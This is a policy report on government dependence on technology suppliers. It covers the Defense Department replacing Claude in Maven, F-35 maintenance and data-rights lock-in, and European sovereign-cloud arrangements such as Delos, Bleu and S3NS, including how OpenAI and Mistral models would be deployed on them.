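Sankar's statement that there was "no operational impact" deserves some skepticism because his company sells Maven, he holds an Army reserve commission, and no auditor has published a comparison of the work before and after the switch. Michael, who led the government's fight against Anthropic, made the claim that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. The claim could still be true, since the leading models were close in ability and had improved over those months.

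If the exit was smooth, that was largely because it was slow. The Department had working copies of Claude throughout, and Anthropic had offered to help. If Anthropic's licence had ended on 27 February with no transition, the copies would have kept running until the hosts shut them down, but using them would have been lawful only if the government could compel Anthropic to supply them. The Department might then have had to choose between breaking the licence and removing Claude from Maven as the war with Iran began.

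Depending on one model also weakened the Department's bargaining position. It had no replacement ready, so it had to order Anthropic to keep supplying Claude even while it was excluding the company. Michael later called relying on one model a mistake. The cost of rewriting and retesting the workflows is not public. According to the Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of potential contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

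The Department has reduced its dependence on any one model developer, but it now relies more on Palantir. Swapping the model inside Maven took a few months, while replacing Maven itself would mean moving the data connections, permissions and map displays, and changing the habits of everyone who uses them.

### Terms that soften a cut-off

Advance notice is the easiest protection to provide against a cutoff, and ordinary federal contracts already provide much of it. The standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while a disagreement is being settled. Another standard clause lets the government extend a service for up to six months, and a third, on continuity of services, requires the outgoing contractor to help with the handover for up to 90 days after the contract expires. None of these clauses applies automatically to the 2025 AI awards. OpenAI has not published how much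 warning it would have to give before ending its classified agreement.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects cloud customers who want to leave. A provider may require no more than two months' notice, and must normally complete the switch within the next 30 days while keeping the service running. The Act was written to address lock-in, so it does much less for a customer whose provider wants to end the contract.

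Agencies also need notice when there is no dispute, because developers retire old models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Judging by how long Maven took, that is short for an agency that must test a replacement and get it authorised for a secret network.

Transition duties specify what the departing supplier must do during the notice period. An agency needs its data and logs in a format that others can read, the standing instructions and workflows written for the old model, and some hours from the engineers who wrote them. The White House's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to guard against lock-in with terms on knowledge transfer and on moving data and models. It exempts national security systems from this, as it does from its rules on training. The Claude migration was unusual in combining a voluntary offer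 from the supplier with an order from the customer, and a less cooperative supplier might offer nothing in future.

An agency can replace a supplier faster if it already reaches several models through one interface, because the accounts, permissions and data connections stay in place. GenAI.mil now offers three models, as Vincent reported in August, and Sankar says the ability to switch between models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. How much this helps depends on how well the agency has tested its workflows on the other models. If it has tuned every workflow to ChatGPT, having Gemini in the same menu saves little work beyond setting up logins. Models that share a cloud host will also all stop if that host does.

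A stored copy of the weights protects an agency against a developer that stops cooperating. Open-weight models already provide this protection, and Nemotron's presence on the Department's list may matter more for that reason than for its abilities, since NVIDIA cannot recall a file that the government has already downloaded. For proprietary models, an agency could use escrow, as in the software industry, where suppliers sometimes deposit their source code with a third party that releases it to customers if the supplier fails. OpenAI's cloud-only condition works against such an arrangement. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it keeps the copies itself. An agency using a copy from escrow would also need suitable chips, people who can run the model and a licence that remains valid despite the dispute.

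These terms are of little use until someone has tested them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires a bank to have an exit plan for each technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test it. A military headquarters could do something similar by blocking its main model for a day, without warning users, and recording which tasks continued, which failed and how long the second model took to take them over. It could then repeat the exercise without the supplier's engineers in the building. The Department has not published any such drill for its AI services.

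## What weapons maintenance shows about reliance on contractors

Armed forces relied on their suppliers' staff long before they bought AI. They own their aircraft, ships and vehicles, but often cannot repair them without the maker's drawings, parts or technicians. The best-documented case is the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds with Pratt & Whitney engines. The United States operates more than 800 of them, and 19 other countries take part in the programme.

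### Who repairs the F-35

Mechanics at each base do the routine work, and depots, which are large military workshops, do the overhauls. The government owns its depots and employs their workers, but GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) explains that Lockheed Martin manages the depot work, provides the guidance and supplies the parts. Defence officials told GAO that they had little influence over critical aspects of this work.

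GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) reports that F-35s suffer significant corrosion that military maintainers cannot repair without contractors, because the military lacks the technical data. A shortage of contractors makes repairs take longer. The programme office receives official copies of technical data, but one official said these were often out of date. The office has to pay for access to the contractor's systems to see the current version. The F-35 programme began in 2001 but did not produce an intellectual property strategy until July 2025, 11 years after GAO recommended one.

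Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025, the share of time that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 per cent, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 per cent. The United States expects to spend $1.6 trillion operating and maintaining its fleet up to 2088. By the mid-2030s, the annual bill will exceed what the services say they can afford by about $1.2 billion.

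Dependence on Lockheed Martin explains only part of this. The programme office blames the military services for buying aircraft first and neglecting depots and spare parts. Pratt & Whitney, another contractor, has met its maintenance targets since 2022. A buyer can therefore rely on a supplier and still get good service if the contract rewards it.

Lockheed Martin's contract did this badly. From 2020 to 2023 the programme office paid the company more than $114 million in performance fees, although readiness and the supply of parts generally stagnated or got worse. The targets were well below what the services needed. Officials told GAO this was partly because the company had a lot of leverage in the negotiations. The contract also let the two sides adjust the readiness rate for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that a service had put off. GAO thought the reasons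 for these adjustments were valid, but the adjustments raised the fee in 19 of 39 periods without making the aircraft any readier to fly.

Congress has ordered the Department to move management of F-35 maintenance from the programme office to the Air Force and Navy by October 2027. The services will still need the data and parts to do the job.

### The logistics system and the partners' filters

The F-35 also sent information back to its maker, Lockheed Martin. The aircraft's logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), handled maintenance, spare parts, training and mission planning. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), the pilot brought back a memory device and ground staff loaded its contents onto the squadron's server. The data then went to a national server and on to a single central computer unit, owned by Lockheed Martin, that served the whole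 world fleet.

Pooling the data is useful because a part that wears out early on Norway's aircraft may be about to fail on Italy's. Lockheed Martin told FlightGlobal that it used the data to improve the aircraft and its support for every customer. But the same records could include pilots' names, the aircraft's locations and how many were ready to fly, all of which would help an enemy.

The partner countries first wrote temporary software patches to hold back some of this data. The War Zone reported that Italy and Norway set up a joint laboratory at a US air base in Florida and began work on a firewall. Defense News (2019) reported that two partners threatened to leave the programme. In August 2018 the Defense Department gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract to build a permanent filter, and by June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had it.

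The filter lets each country decide what to withhold. This is a sensible compromise because Lockheed Martin still gets the wear-and-tear data that helps everyone. But the countries had to trust the company to build a filter that limits its own access to their data, and the filter gave them no control over the logistics software itself.

In 2020 the Department announced that it would replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The first new servers arrived that September, still running ALIS software, and the change has since gone ahead in stages. GAO had also recommended in 2018 that the programme test how the F-35 would operate if disconnected from ALIS for long periods. A headquarters could test its reliance on an AI model in the same way.

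### The "kill switch" claim

In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and Europeans began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold them. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German radar maker, told the newspaper Bild that a remote "kill switch" was more than a rumour. He offered no evidence, and said withholding mission data would be an easier way to ground the aircraft.

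The F-35 programme office replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's defence chief said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Lockheed Martin assured Switzerland that remote blocking "is not possible" and that the Swiss could use the aircraft independently to defend themselves, according to Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information*.

The claim that the F-35 has a hidden switch that could ground it is probably false. Nobody has produced a document, testimony from a former engineer or an incident to support it. Such a switch would also be a serious risk for the United States, which flies more F-35s than any other country, because an enemy who found it could ground the American fleet too. But the denials come from people who are selling the aircraft or defending a decision to buy it, and customers cannot inspect all of its software.

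The US government hardly needs one, because it has slower means of putting pressure on a customer:

- Spare parts. F-35 countries share a common pool of parts, and each part belongs to the US government until someone installs it in an aircraft. Washington could send a country's parts elsewhere.
- Software. Only the maker can supply major upgrades, and even the US military has to wait for them. The Aviationist (2026) reported a finding by the Pentagon's testing office that none of the jets delivered in fiscal 2025 with the newest computers was fit for combat.
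- Mission data. These files help the aircraft recognise hostile radars and missiles. Laboratories in Florida prepare them, some with partner countries' own staff. A jet with old files can still take off, but it may not recognise a radar that the enemy introduced last month.

A country cut off from all three could fly its F-35s at first but would then lose aircraft to missing parts and outdated files. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long this would take. Israel is in a stronger position than most because it negotiated the right to add its own systems to the jets.

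### What the government may do with a supplier's designs

When the Defense Department buys a weapon, it normally receives a licence to use the supplier's technical data (recorded information such as drawings, test results and manuals) rather than ownership of the design. The type of licence depends mainly on who paid to develop the item, and the Department's purchasing rules list the types under *Government rights*.

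| Class of right | When it normally applies | What the government may do with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all of the development | Anything, including publishing the data or giving it to a competitor |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the company shared the cost | Use it freely inside the government and give it to other companies for government work, but not for commercial use; after a set period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
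| Limited rights | The company paid for all of the development | Use it inside the government, but not to manufacture the item; share it outside only with permission or in a few listed cases, such as an emergency repair |
| Specially negotiated rights | The two sides agree on something else | Whatever the licence allows, but never less than limited rights |

Suppose the Army has limited rights in the drawings for a pump. Its own mechanics may consult them, but the Army may not use them to make a new pump. It may give them to a cheaper repair firm only in an emergency, and the firm must destroy its copies afterwards.

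The government gets unlimited rights in the data it needs to install, operate or maintain an item, or to train people to use it, no matter who paid for the design. But this rule leaves out "detailed manufacturing or process data", which the standard contract clause, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023), defines as the steps, sequences and conditions that the maker uses to produce an item. A deep repair often repeats some of those steps, so the company can claim a page of instructions as manufacturing data while the government claims the same page as maintenance data. GAO asked Congress in 2025 to clear this up, but had recorded no action as of September 2026.

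A right to data is also useless if the supplier doesn't deliver the data. A contract has to list the documents that the supplier must hand over, and someone has to check them when they arrive. The office that runs the Navy's F/A-18 fighter inspects a 5 per cent sample of each delivery and sends back the whole batch if it finds an error. It rejected about 80 per cent of deliveries because the company had marked them with improper restrictions.

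GAO calls the result "vendor lock", in which a buyer has to go back to a single supplier. F/A-18 maintainers have tried for more than ten years to get the rights to some radio cables, and take cables from grounded aircraft when they run out. On one of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ships, a repair firm would not finish replacing a crane's hydraulic motor unless the original maker was present. The ship waited two and a half weeks for the maker to come, which shipyard staff considered quick.

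Buyers can avoid some of this if they act while suppliers are still competing. When the Army chose a company to fit a new gun to its Stryker armoured vehicle, it gave bidders credit for offering more data rights and got a complete set of designs for that work. It had not done so for the original vehicle, and in 2024 it had to sign a five-year support contract for that vehicle, without competition, for about $534 million.

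### The right to repair

In the military, "right to repair" means that suppliers must give the armed forces the manuals, tools and software they need to do their own repairs. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to put this requirement into new contracts and to seek it in existing ones. As an example, Army leaders said a small knob on a Black Hawk helicopter's display would cost the Army about $15 to make, but it had to buy a whole new display unit for about $47,000.

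In 2025 both chambers of Congress put repair provisions in their versions of the annual defence policy bill, but negotiators took them out of the final text that December. On 4 June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved its bill for fiscal 2027 with an amendment from Representative Pat Harrigan that would secure the Department's access to critical repair data. "We got right to repair done," Harrigan said, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). His claim was premature, since the 2025 provisions had got further before they failed.

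In July the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing the service "significant" problems, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues* (2026). The dispute was still open on 28 October, when Jovovic (2026), in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, urged lawmakers to balance the military's wish for more data against industry's fear of losing revenue and control of its designs.

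Industry has a serious argument for limiting the design data it gives the government. A company that paid for a design itself may lose that investment if the government passes the drawings to a rival, so it will either charge more at the start or keep its best technology out of defence work. Officials also told GAO that asking for more data than a programme needs can raise the price or lead companies not to bid.

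The argument is weaker when taxpayers paid for the design, or when only the military's own mechanics will see the data, since they may already use limited-rights data inside the government. Often the main obstacle for them is that the contract never required the company to deliver the data. A law could require delivery for the government's own repairs and keep the stricter rules on sharing with competitors. Such a law would not let the Army make the $15 knob if the company paid for the design, because limited rights do not allow that.

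### How far AI resembles a fighter jet

An AI model on an agency's own computers is like an F-35 in a customer's hangar. If the supplier stops supporting it, it will still work at first but will gradually become outdated. A model on the developer's servers is much easier to cut off than any aircraft, because the developer can close the agency's account.

**Manuals, training methods and weights.** The weights are comparable to the aircraft, not to its manual. An agency that has them can run the model but cannot use them to look up the cause of a fault. A mechanic with the right drawing can find and replace a cracked bracket, but nobody can reliably identify the weights behind a particular wrong answer, and even the developer has no manual for doing so.

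Developers usually deal with a serious fault by training the model further or training a new one. Their training methods and data are therefore the equivalent of manufacturing data, which the maintenance exception leaves out. If Congress applied the weapons rules to AI unchanged, an agency might get the right to little more than a user guide. Even with the full training methods and data, it would need a huge data centre to use them.

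An agency would get more practical help from a copy of the weights, permission to fine-tune them and a good set of test questions to check the result. The Department's August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programmes partly reflects this. According to Business Law Today, the guide aims for the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life. Ordinary maintenance rights do not usually cover upgrades. The leading models were developed with private money, so the Department has to bargain for most of these rights.

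The comparison between weapons and AI models is weakest for spare parts and model updates. Each broken aircraft canopy has to be replaced with a new one, and Lockheed Martin's own study found that suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand for 48 F-35 parts. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so a single delivery of a model's weights can serve every computer an agency owns. The weights don't wear out, but the chips that run them do, and the agency must buy replacements as it would for any other part.

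Model updates are closer to the F-35's mission data. Without them, the model stays as good as it was on delivery, but it has no information about a missile that appeared later. An agency can make up for this more easily than an air force can, because it can attach recent reports to a question without the developer's help. Attaching reports does not give an old model the better reasoning of a new one.

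**Field technicians and forward-deployed engineers** are the closest match. Both solve problems quickly and take much of what they have learnt with them when they leave. The ship's crane had to wait for one person from one company. A command whose AI workflows were all written by a developer's engineers could face a similar wait, even after finding a replacement with a clearance. The customer can guard against this by having its own staff build the workflows alongside the engineers.

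In the past, the Defense Department often preferred to let contractors maintain its weapons, so it bought little technical data and later found the missing data expensive or impossible to get. The F-35 became dependent on its maker through decisions like these. An agency makes a similar choice when it lets a developer's engineers run everything because this is quicker in the first year.

The Department replaced Claude on most of its classified systems in about seven months, but an air force could not replace its F-35s with another stealth fighter that quickly. As long as several good models remain available, competition between them protects an agency better than repair rights would.

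AI developers can also leave more easily than weapons makers. Lockheed Martin earns most of its money from governments, so it is unlikely to abandon the F-35. Defence is a small part of large technology companies' business, and their staff may object to it. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the drone-imagery programme from which the Maven software grew, and Google chose not to seek more of that work when its contract ended. Maven survived because Palantir and other companies took on the work, whereas F-35 customers cannot replace Lockheed Martin.

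## European sovereign clouds and the separation of supplier from operator

European governments rely on American cloud companies. In the Bundestag's *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen* (2026), the opposition party Die Linke said that 96 per cent of German public employees work with Microsoft products every day. The government's reply listed 74,349 workplaces with Microsoft licences under the interior ministry alone, only 10,821 of which also had alternative software.

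A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed so that a foreign supplier or government cannot read its data or shut it down. In most European versions, an American company supplies the software, and a local company owns the machines and employs the people with administrator rights. Customers want protection from American legal orders to hand over data and from American sanctions that would end the service.

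### Disclosure under the CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. A provider under US jurisdiction that receives a warrant or another legal order must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is held. The provider can challenge the order in court.

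The Act applies to data that a company controls, so moving files from Virginia to Frankfurt achieves little if the same company can still open them. The French Senate questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, about this on 10 June 2025. heise's *Not sovereign* explains that the hearing concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body for French schools and town halls. PPC Land reports that a senator asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux could not, but said that such a transfer had never happened. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that Microsoft also said it would contest such demands.

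Any American provider would have to give the same answer, because no company can promise to win every court case. Microsoft has since added protections to its European cloud. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle* lists control of access by European staff and encryption controlled by the customer. Microsoft has also set up a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres. When an engineer outside Europe needs access, a Microsoft employee living in Europe is supposed to approve the session and watch it. This is close to the digital escort scheme, and it works only if the watcher understands the engineer's commands. The watcher also works for a company whose American parent must obey US court orders.

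Encryption with keys that only the customer holds is stronger protection, because Microsoft could then hand over only encrypted text. It works well for stored files but does much less for a language model, which can only work on decrypted prompts.

The CLOUD Act mainly serves criminal investigations. For a defence ministry, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is probably the greater worry. It has allowed US intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each target, and the provider is normally forbidden to tell the customer.

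### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. American companies need permission to provide services to a sanctioned person. In May, according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

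Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC". Brad Smith, its president, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. But Microsoft had been in touch with the court throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". The denial can still be true, because the court kept its service while Khan lost his. Microsoft did not reveal who disabled the account.

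Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward went further in February 2026, telling British MPs that terminating Khan's service was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). When an MP replied that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward answered "We did", then pointed out that the court can switch its own users on and off, as Parliament can. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. The company went back to its 2025 wording.

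The public record therefore does not settle who cut Khan off. An administrator at either the court or Microsoft could have done it. The answer matters more for judging Microsoft's honesty than for judging the danger to other customers, because even if the court did it, Microsoft faced penalties under US law for continuing to serve Khan.

The United States later also imposed sanctions on four of the court's judges. In October 2025 the ICC decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite developed for the German government, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025). Die Linke noted that Microsoft had said it would not block customers' accounts in future cases, but that the company could change its mind at any time. Microsoft might also have to block accounts to comply with American law.

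### Microsoft's German data trustee

Microsoft had tried to put its German customers' data out of its own reach years before the ICC case. Its German cloud, announced in 2015 and opened in 2016, ran in data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as "data trustee" and controlled access to customers' data under German law.

A Microsoft engineer who had to repair a storage server had no standing right to enter the part of the system that held customer data, and had to ask T-Systems or the customer for access. T-Systems could refuse. If it agreed, it opened access for that task, supervised the session and closed access afterwards. The procedure resembles digital escorting, except that the supervisor worked for an independent company with a legal duty to the customer. If an American court asked for the data, Microsoft could then argue that it did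 not control them.

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for its German cloud in August 2018 and closed the service in October 2021. It said that customers' needs had shifted and that isolation from its worldwide cloud made the German one less flexible. New features arrived late or not at all, and customers reportedly paid about a quarter more than for the ordinary service. The 2018 announcement came five months after the CLOUD Act passed, but Microsoft did not give the Act as a reason. Nobody seems to have broken the trustee's legal protection, but too few customers wanted to pay more for an older product.

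### Bleu and S3NS in France

The French design goes further and puts a French company in charge of the whole service. Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, runs Microsoft's Azure and Microsoft 365 for the public sector and essential services, according to Technology Magazine (2025). S3NS, a company controlled by the defence group Thales, does the same with Google's cloud software. Microsoft and Google staff are not supposed to have access to the running systems.

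France checks such services against a standard called SecNumCloud, which the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI maintains. The 2022 version has rules on ownership as well as security:

- The provider must have its headquarters in the European Union and must store and process customers' data there.
- A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24 per cent, and all such shareholders together at most 39 per cent.
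- A supplier from outside the EU must have no technical means of obtaining the data.
- The provider must be able to keep the service going with its own skills or with other suppliers.

The ownership limits are meant to address the CLOUD Act's test of control. An American court can order Google to produce data it controls, but a minority stake in S3NS should not give Google control of a French ministry's files. ANSSI qualified S3NS's main service in December 2025, when Bleu was still going through the process and hoped to finish in 2026.

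### Delos in Germany

Germany's second attempt is Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024) sets out the division of work. Delos owns the infrastructure and licenses the products to public bodies. Arvato Systems, an IT company in the Bertelsmann group, runs the platform day to day with German staff who have passed security checks. Microsoft supplies the technology. The companies also intend the platform to hold some classified data, and officials' talks with Microsoft concerned the lowest of Germany's four secrecy grades.

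The German government looked at Delos largely because Microsoft had announced that it would develop its products mainly or only as cloud services, and Delos promised a sovereign way to keep using them. The Bundestag's *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung* (2024), a set of government answers to Die Linke, records that Microsoft gave no assurance about the long-term future of office software installed on the government's own machines.

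Delos has taken longer than planned. A Delos manager said in late 2024 that the cloud should be ready for production use from January 2026. By then, according to BTW Media, Delos had opened operations centres near Gütersloh and Leipzig, but its data centres were still in final preparation. In May 2026 the state theatre in Stuttgart began a pilot with Office 365 and some Azure services. According to a motion by members of the Landtag Baden-Württemberg (2025), a state parliament, the whole German administration should be able to use the platform from early 2027.

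The German armed forces have chosen a stricter separation for part of their work. In May 2025 their IT company, BWI, ordered two air-gapped installations of Google's cloud software, which BWI will run in its own data centres.

### Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to spend €7.8 billion on it by 2040. It has separate machines, accounts and billing from the rest of AWS. Amazon's German subsidiaries own and run it, EU citizens manage it, and only staff living in the EU operate it.

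Amazon engineers in Seattle should be unable to access the system, which helps protect against a rogue employee or a stolen password. This separation is weaker protection against a legal order to the parent company, because a US court could find that Amazon controls its subsidiary. Amazon responds that its hardware prevents even its own operators from reading data in use, and that customers can keep their encryption keys elsewhere.

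The table compares the designs. Details vary by product and contract.

| Service | Who employs the operators | Who holds the encryption keys | Who approves updates | If the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's German cloud (closed 2021) | Microsoft, with T-Systems controlling access to customer data | Keys stayed in the German system; customers could manage some | Microsoft | No independent operator to take over the software |
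| Bleu | Bleu | Bleu, or the customer for some services | Bleu installs Microsoft's code | SecNumCloud requires the ability to carry on |
| S3NS | S3NS | S3NS, or the customer for some services | S3NS inspects Google's code, then installs it | As for Bleu |
| Delos | Arvato Systems, for Delos | Not clear from public descriptions | Delos and Arvato install Microsoft's code | Temporary operation alone, with rights to Microsoft's code |
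| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German companies | Amazon's key service in the EU, or the customer | Amazon's EU staff | European staff have a copy of the source code |

### The supplier still writes the code

All of these clouds run software from an American company, which keeps sending new versions. The German government told the Bundestag that a cloud of Delos's size unavoidably needs updates, and that these require a technical connection between Microsoft and Delos. In September 2024 the government was still examining how to build that connection to the standards of the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI.

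When Microsoft sends an update to the email service over the link, the operator's staff scan it, try it on a test system and install it. A scan can find known malicious code, but it is unlikely to find a function that copies certain messages under a rare condition, hidden in millions of lines the operator did not write. The operator can refuse the update, but the old version may contain a security flaw that attackers can now study because Microsoft has published the repair. In practice, an operator can delay a routine update for a while but can't keep refusing updates.

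adesso, a consultancy that sells services on Delos, advertises "authority-controlled updates" and physical separation from Microsoft. The phrase could mean that an official may reject a version, or only that an official chooses the hour when the operator installs it. BTW Media raised the same point when it asked which team can delay or reject a Microsoft update.

German contracts also contain a "no-spy clause", in which the supplier promises that its product has no hidden functions harmful to the customer. The clause makes the supplier liable for a breach but, as the government admitted, cannot prevent one. Officials also said they could not routinely check compliance with the many terms in these contracts and knew of no case in which the contractual penalties had been applied.

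A local operator still makes it harder for a supplier to misuse its position. An engineer with administrator rights can open one official's files in a minute. A supplier that can only send code must build the misuse into a product, get it through other people's tests and leave them a copy. This leaves evidence and is hard to do secretly on request. The CLOUD Act also requires a company to disclose data it controls, which is much less than requiring it to plant spyware in a foreign government's cloud.

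AI models are harder to check than other software, because engineers can read source code but not a model's weights. A local operator would have to use its own questions to test each new model, and those tests would have the same limits as the testing of Claude.

### Running without the supplier

heise's *"Sovereign" cloud 10 to 20 % more expensive than Microsoft's public cloud* describes one purpose of Delos as "temporary autonomous operation in an emergency", without giving a number of days. Milward told the British MPs that Azure Local, a Microsoft product for customers' own premises, can run disconnected "over a period of time" for certain kinds of work. Amazon claims more. It says that it designed its European cloud to continue indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world, and that authorised staff in Europe have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

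These statements describe how the clouds are designed. A useful test would be to cut the link to the supplier for several months and have the operator's own engineers repair a serious security flaw in code they did not write. Keeping the servers running for a weekend proves little, because a cloud that loses its updates fails slowly. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director, has acknowledged that SecNumCloud providers still depend on foreign technology and could not run indefinitely without updates.

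Microsoft and its European partners have tried to prepare for the possibility that Microsoft is forced to suspend services in Europe. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend services to European governments, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use in an emergency. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) announced that Delos had signed an agreement in November 2025 meant to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's services in Europe. According to Techzine, Delos could use the necessary Microsoft code to keep serving affected customers in its own cloud. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) linked the deal to the sanctions on the ICC.

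If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop serving a German ministry that used the ordinary Azure cloud, the agreement would allow the ministry to move to Delos. But Delos would need spare machines and staff, and the ministry would have to transfer years of email and files while its old service was closing. The agreement also depends on Microsoft, which would be under the order. If Washington forbade Microsoft to honour it, Delos would be much better off with the code already on its own servers than with a right to request it.

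Delos and Bleu also agreed to help each other in "extreme scenarios" such as military conflict or cyberattacks, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*. The agreement would help if an attack disabled one country's data centres, but much less if Microsoft stopped sending updates, because both companies run Microsoft's software.

Delos announced prices 15 per cent above Microsoft's German list price. The manager who first gave the figure attributed the surcharge to federal requirements and the small number of customers, and wanted to bring it closer to 10 per cent. heise reported that at least six German states were planning to use Microsoft's cheaper public cloud instead. The trustee service had the same difficulty. When there are fewer customers, each pays more of the fixed costs, which discourages others from joining.

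### OpenAI on Delos

In September 2025 OpenAI and SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", a plan to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos. OpenAI described a service for government employees, built on Microsoft's Azure technology, and planned to launch it in 2026. The companies do not appear to have confirmed that it has started. According to SAP (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised "the highest standards of sovereignty".

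In late 2024, heise reported that Delos would at first lack some features, including special AI hardware. SAP has since planned to expand it to 4,000 AI processors.

If Delos's normal rules apply to the deal, OpenAI trains the model, Microsoft supplies the software that serves it, Delos owns the machines and Arvato's vetted staff have the administrator rights. OpenAI would decide what the model refuses and when to offer a new model. It has not said whether its employees could log in, read flagged prompts or change the filters.

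OpenAI would have trouble combining this with the safeguards it describes for its American classified contract. If it ran its own classifiers in Germany too, German officials' prompts would be within reach of an American company, and therefore of the CLOUD Act. Without them, OpenAI would know as little about how the model was used as Anthropic did about Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Delos's staff could review the classifiers' alerts themselves, but they would then be enforcing a foreign company's usage rules on their own government.

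Sanctions would affect the model differently from the data. If the weights were on Delos's machines, an American order to OpenAI would stop new versions but not the installed one, unless the software needed regular approval from Microsoft or OpenAI. The published plan leaves this open, and a German agency should settle it before relying on the service for any work.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

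In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains large language models. The agreement lets all the armed services, as well as public bodies such as the atomic energy commission and the aerospace laboratory ONERA, use Mistral's models, software and expert help. The ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, manages the work. The ministry said the tools would run on French infrastructure so that it kept control of its data, and that the models could be adapted to military needs.

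The ministry can therefore be the operator as well as the customer. Its defence AI agency has a classified supercomputer near Paris, Asgard, which would suit the most sensitive uses. In its announcement, the ministry did not say which machines would run which models, who would have administrator rights, or whether Mistral's engineers would work on classified systems. Any engineers who did would need French security clearance.

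Mistral is French, but it has offices and investors in the United States, so it is not entirely beyond the reach of American courts. The location of the data protects France better, because Mistral has nothing to hand over if the prompts stay on the ministry's machines and the company has no account there. Sanctions are also less of a threat to a French supplier. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could go on using those models if the company failed or a foreign buyer took it over. France's foreign investment rules would let the government block a foreign takeover.

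The arrangement still depends on American hardware, because Mistral trains its models mainly on NVIDIA's chips. The ministry also gives up some capability for its independence, since Mistral's models have usually trailed the best American ones.
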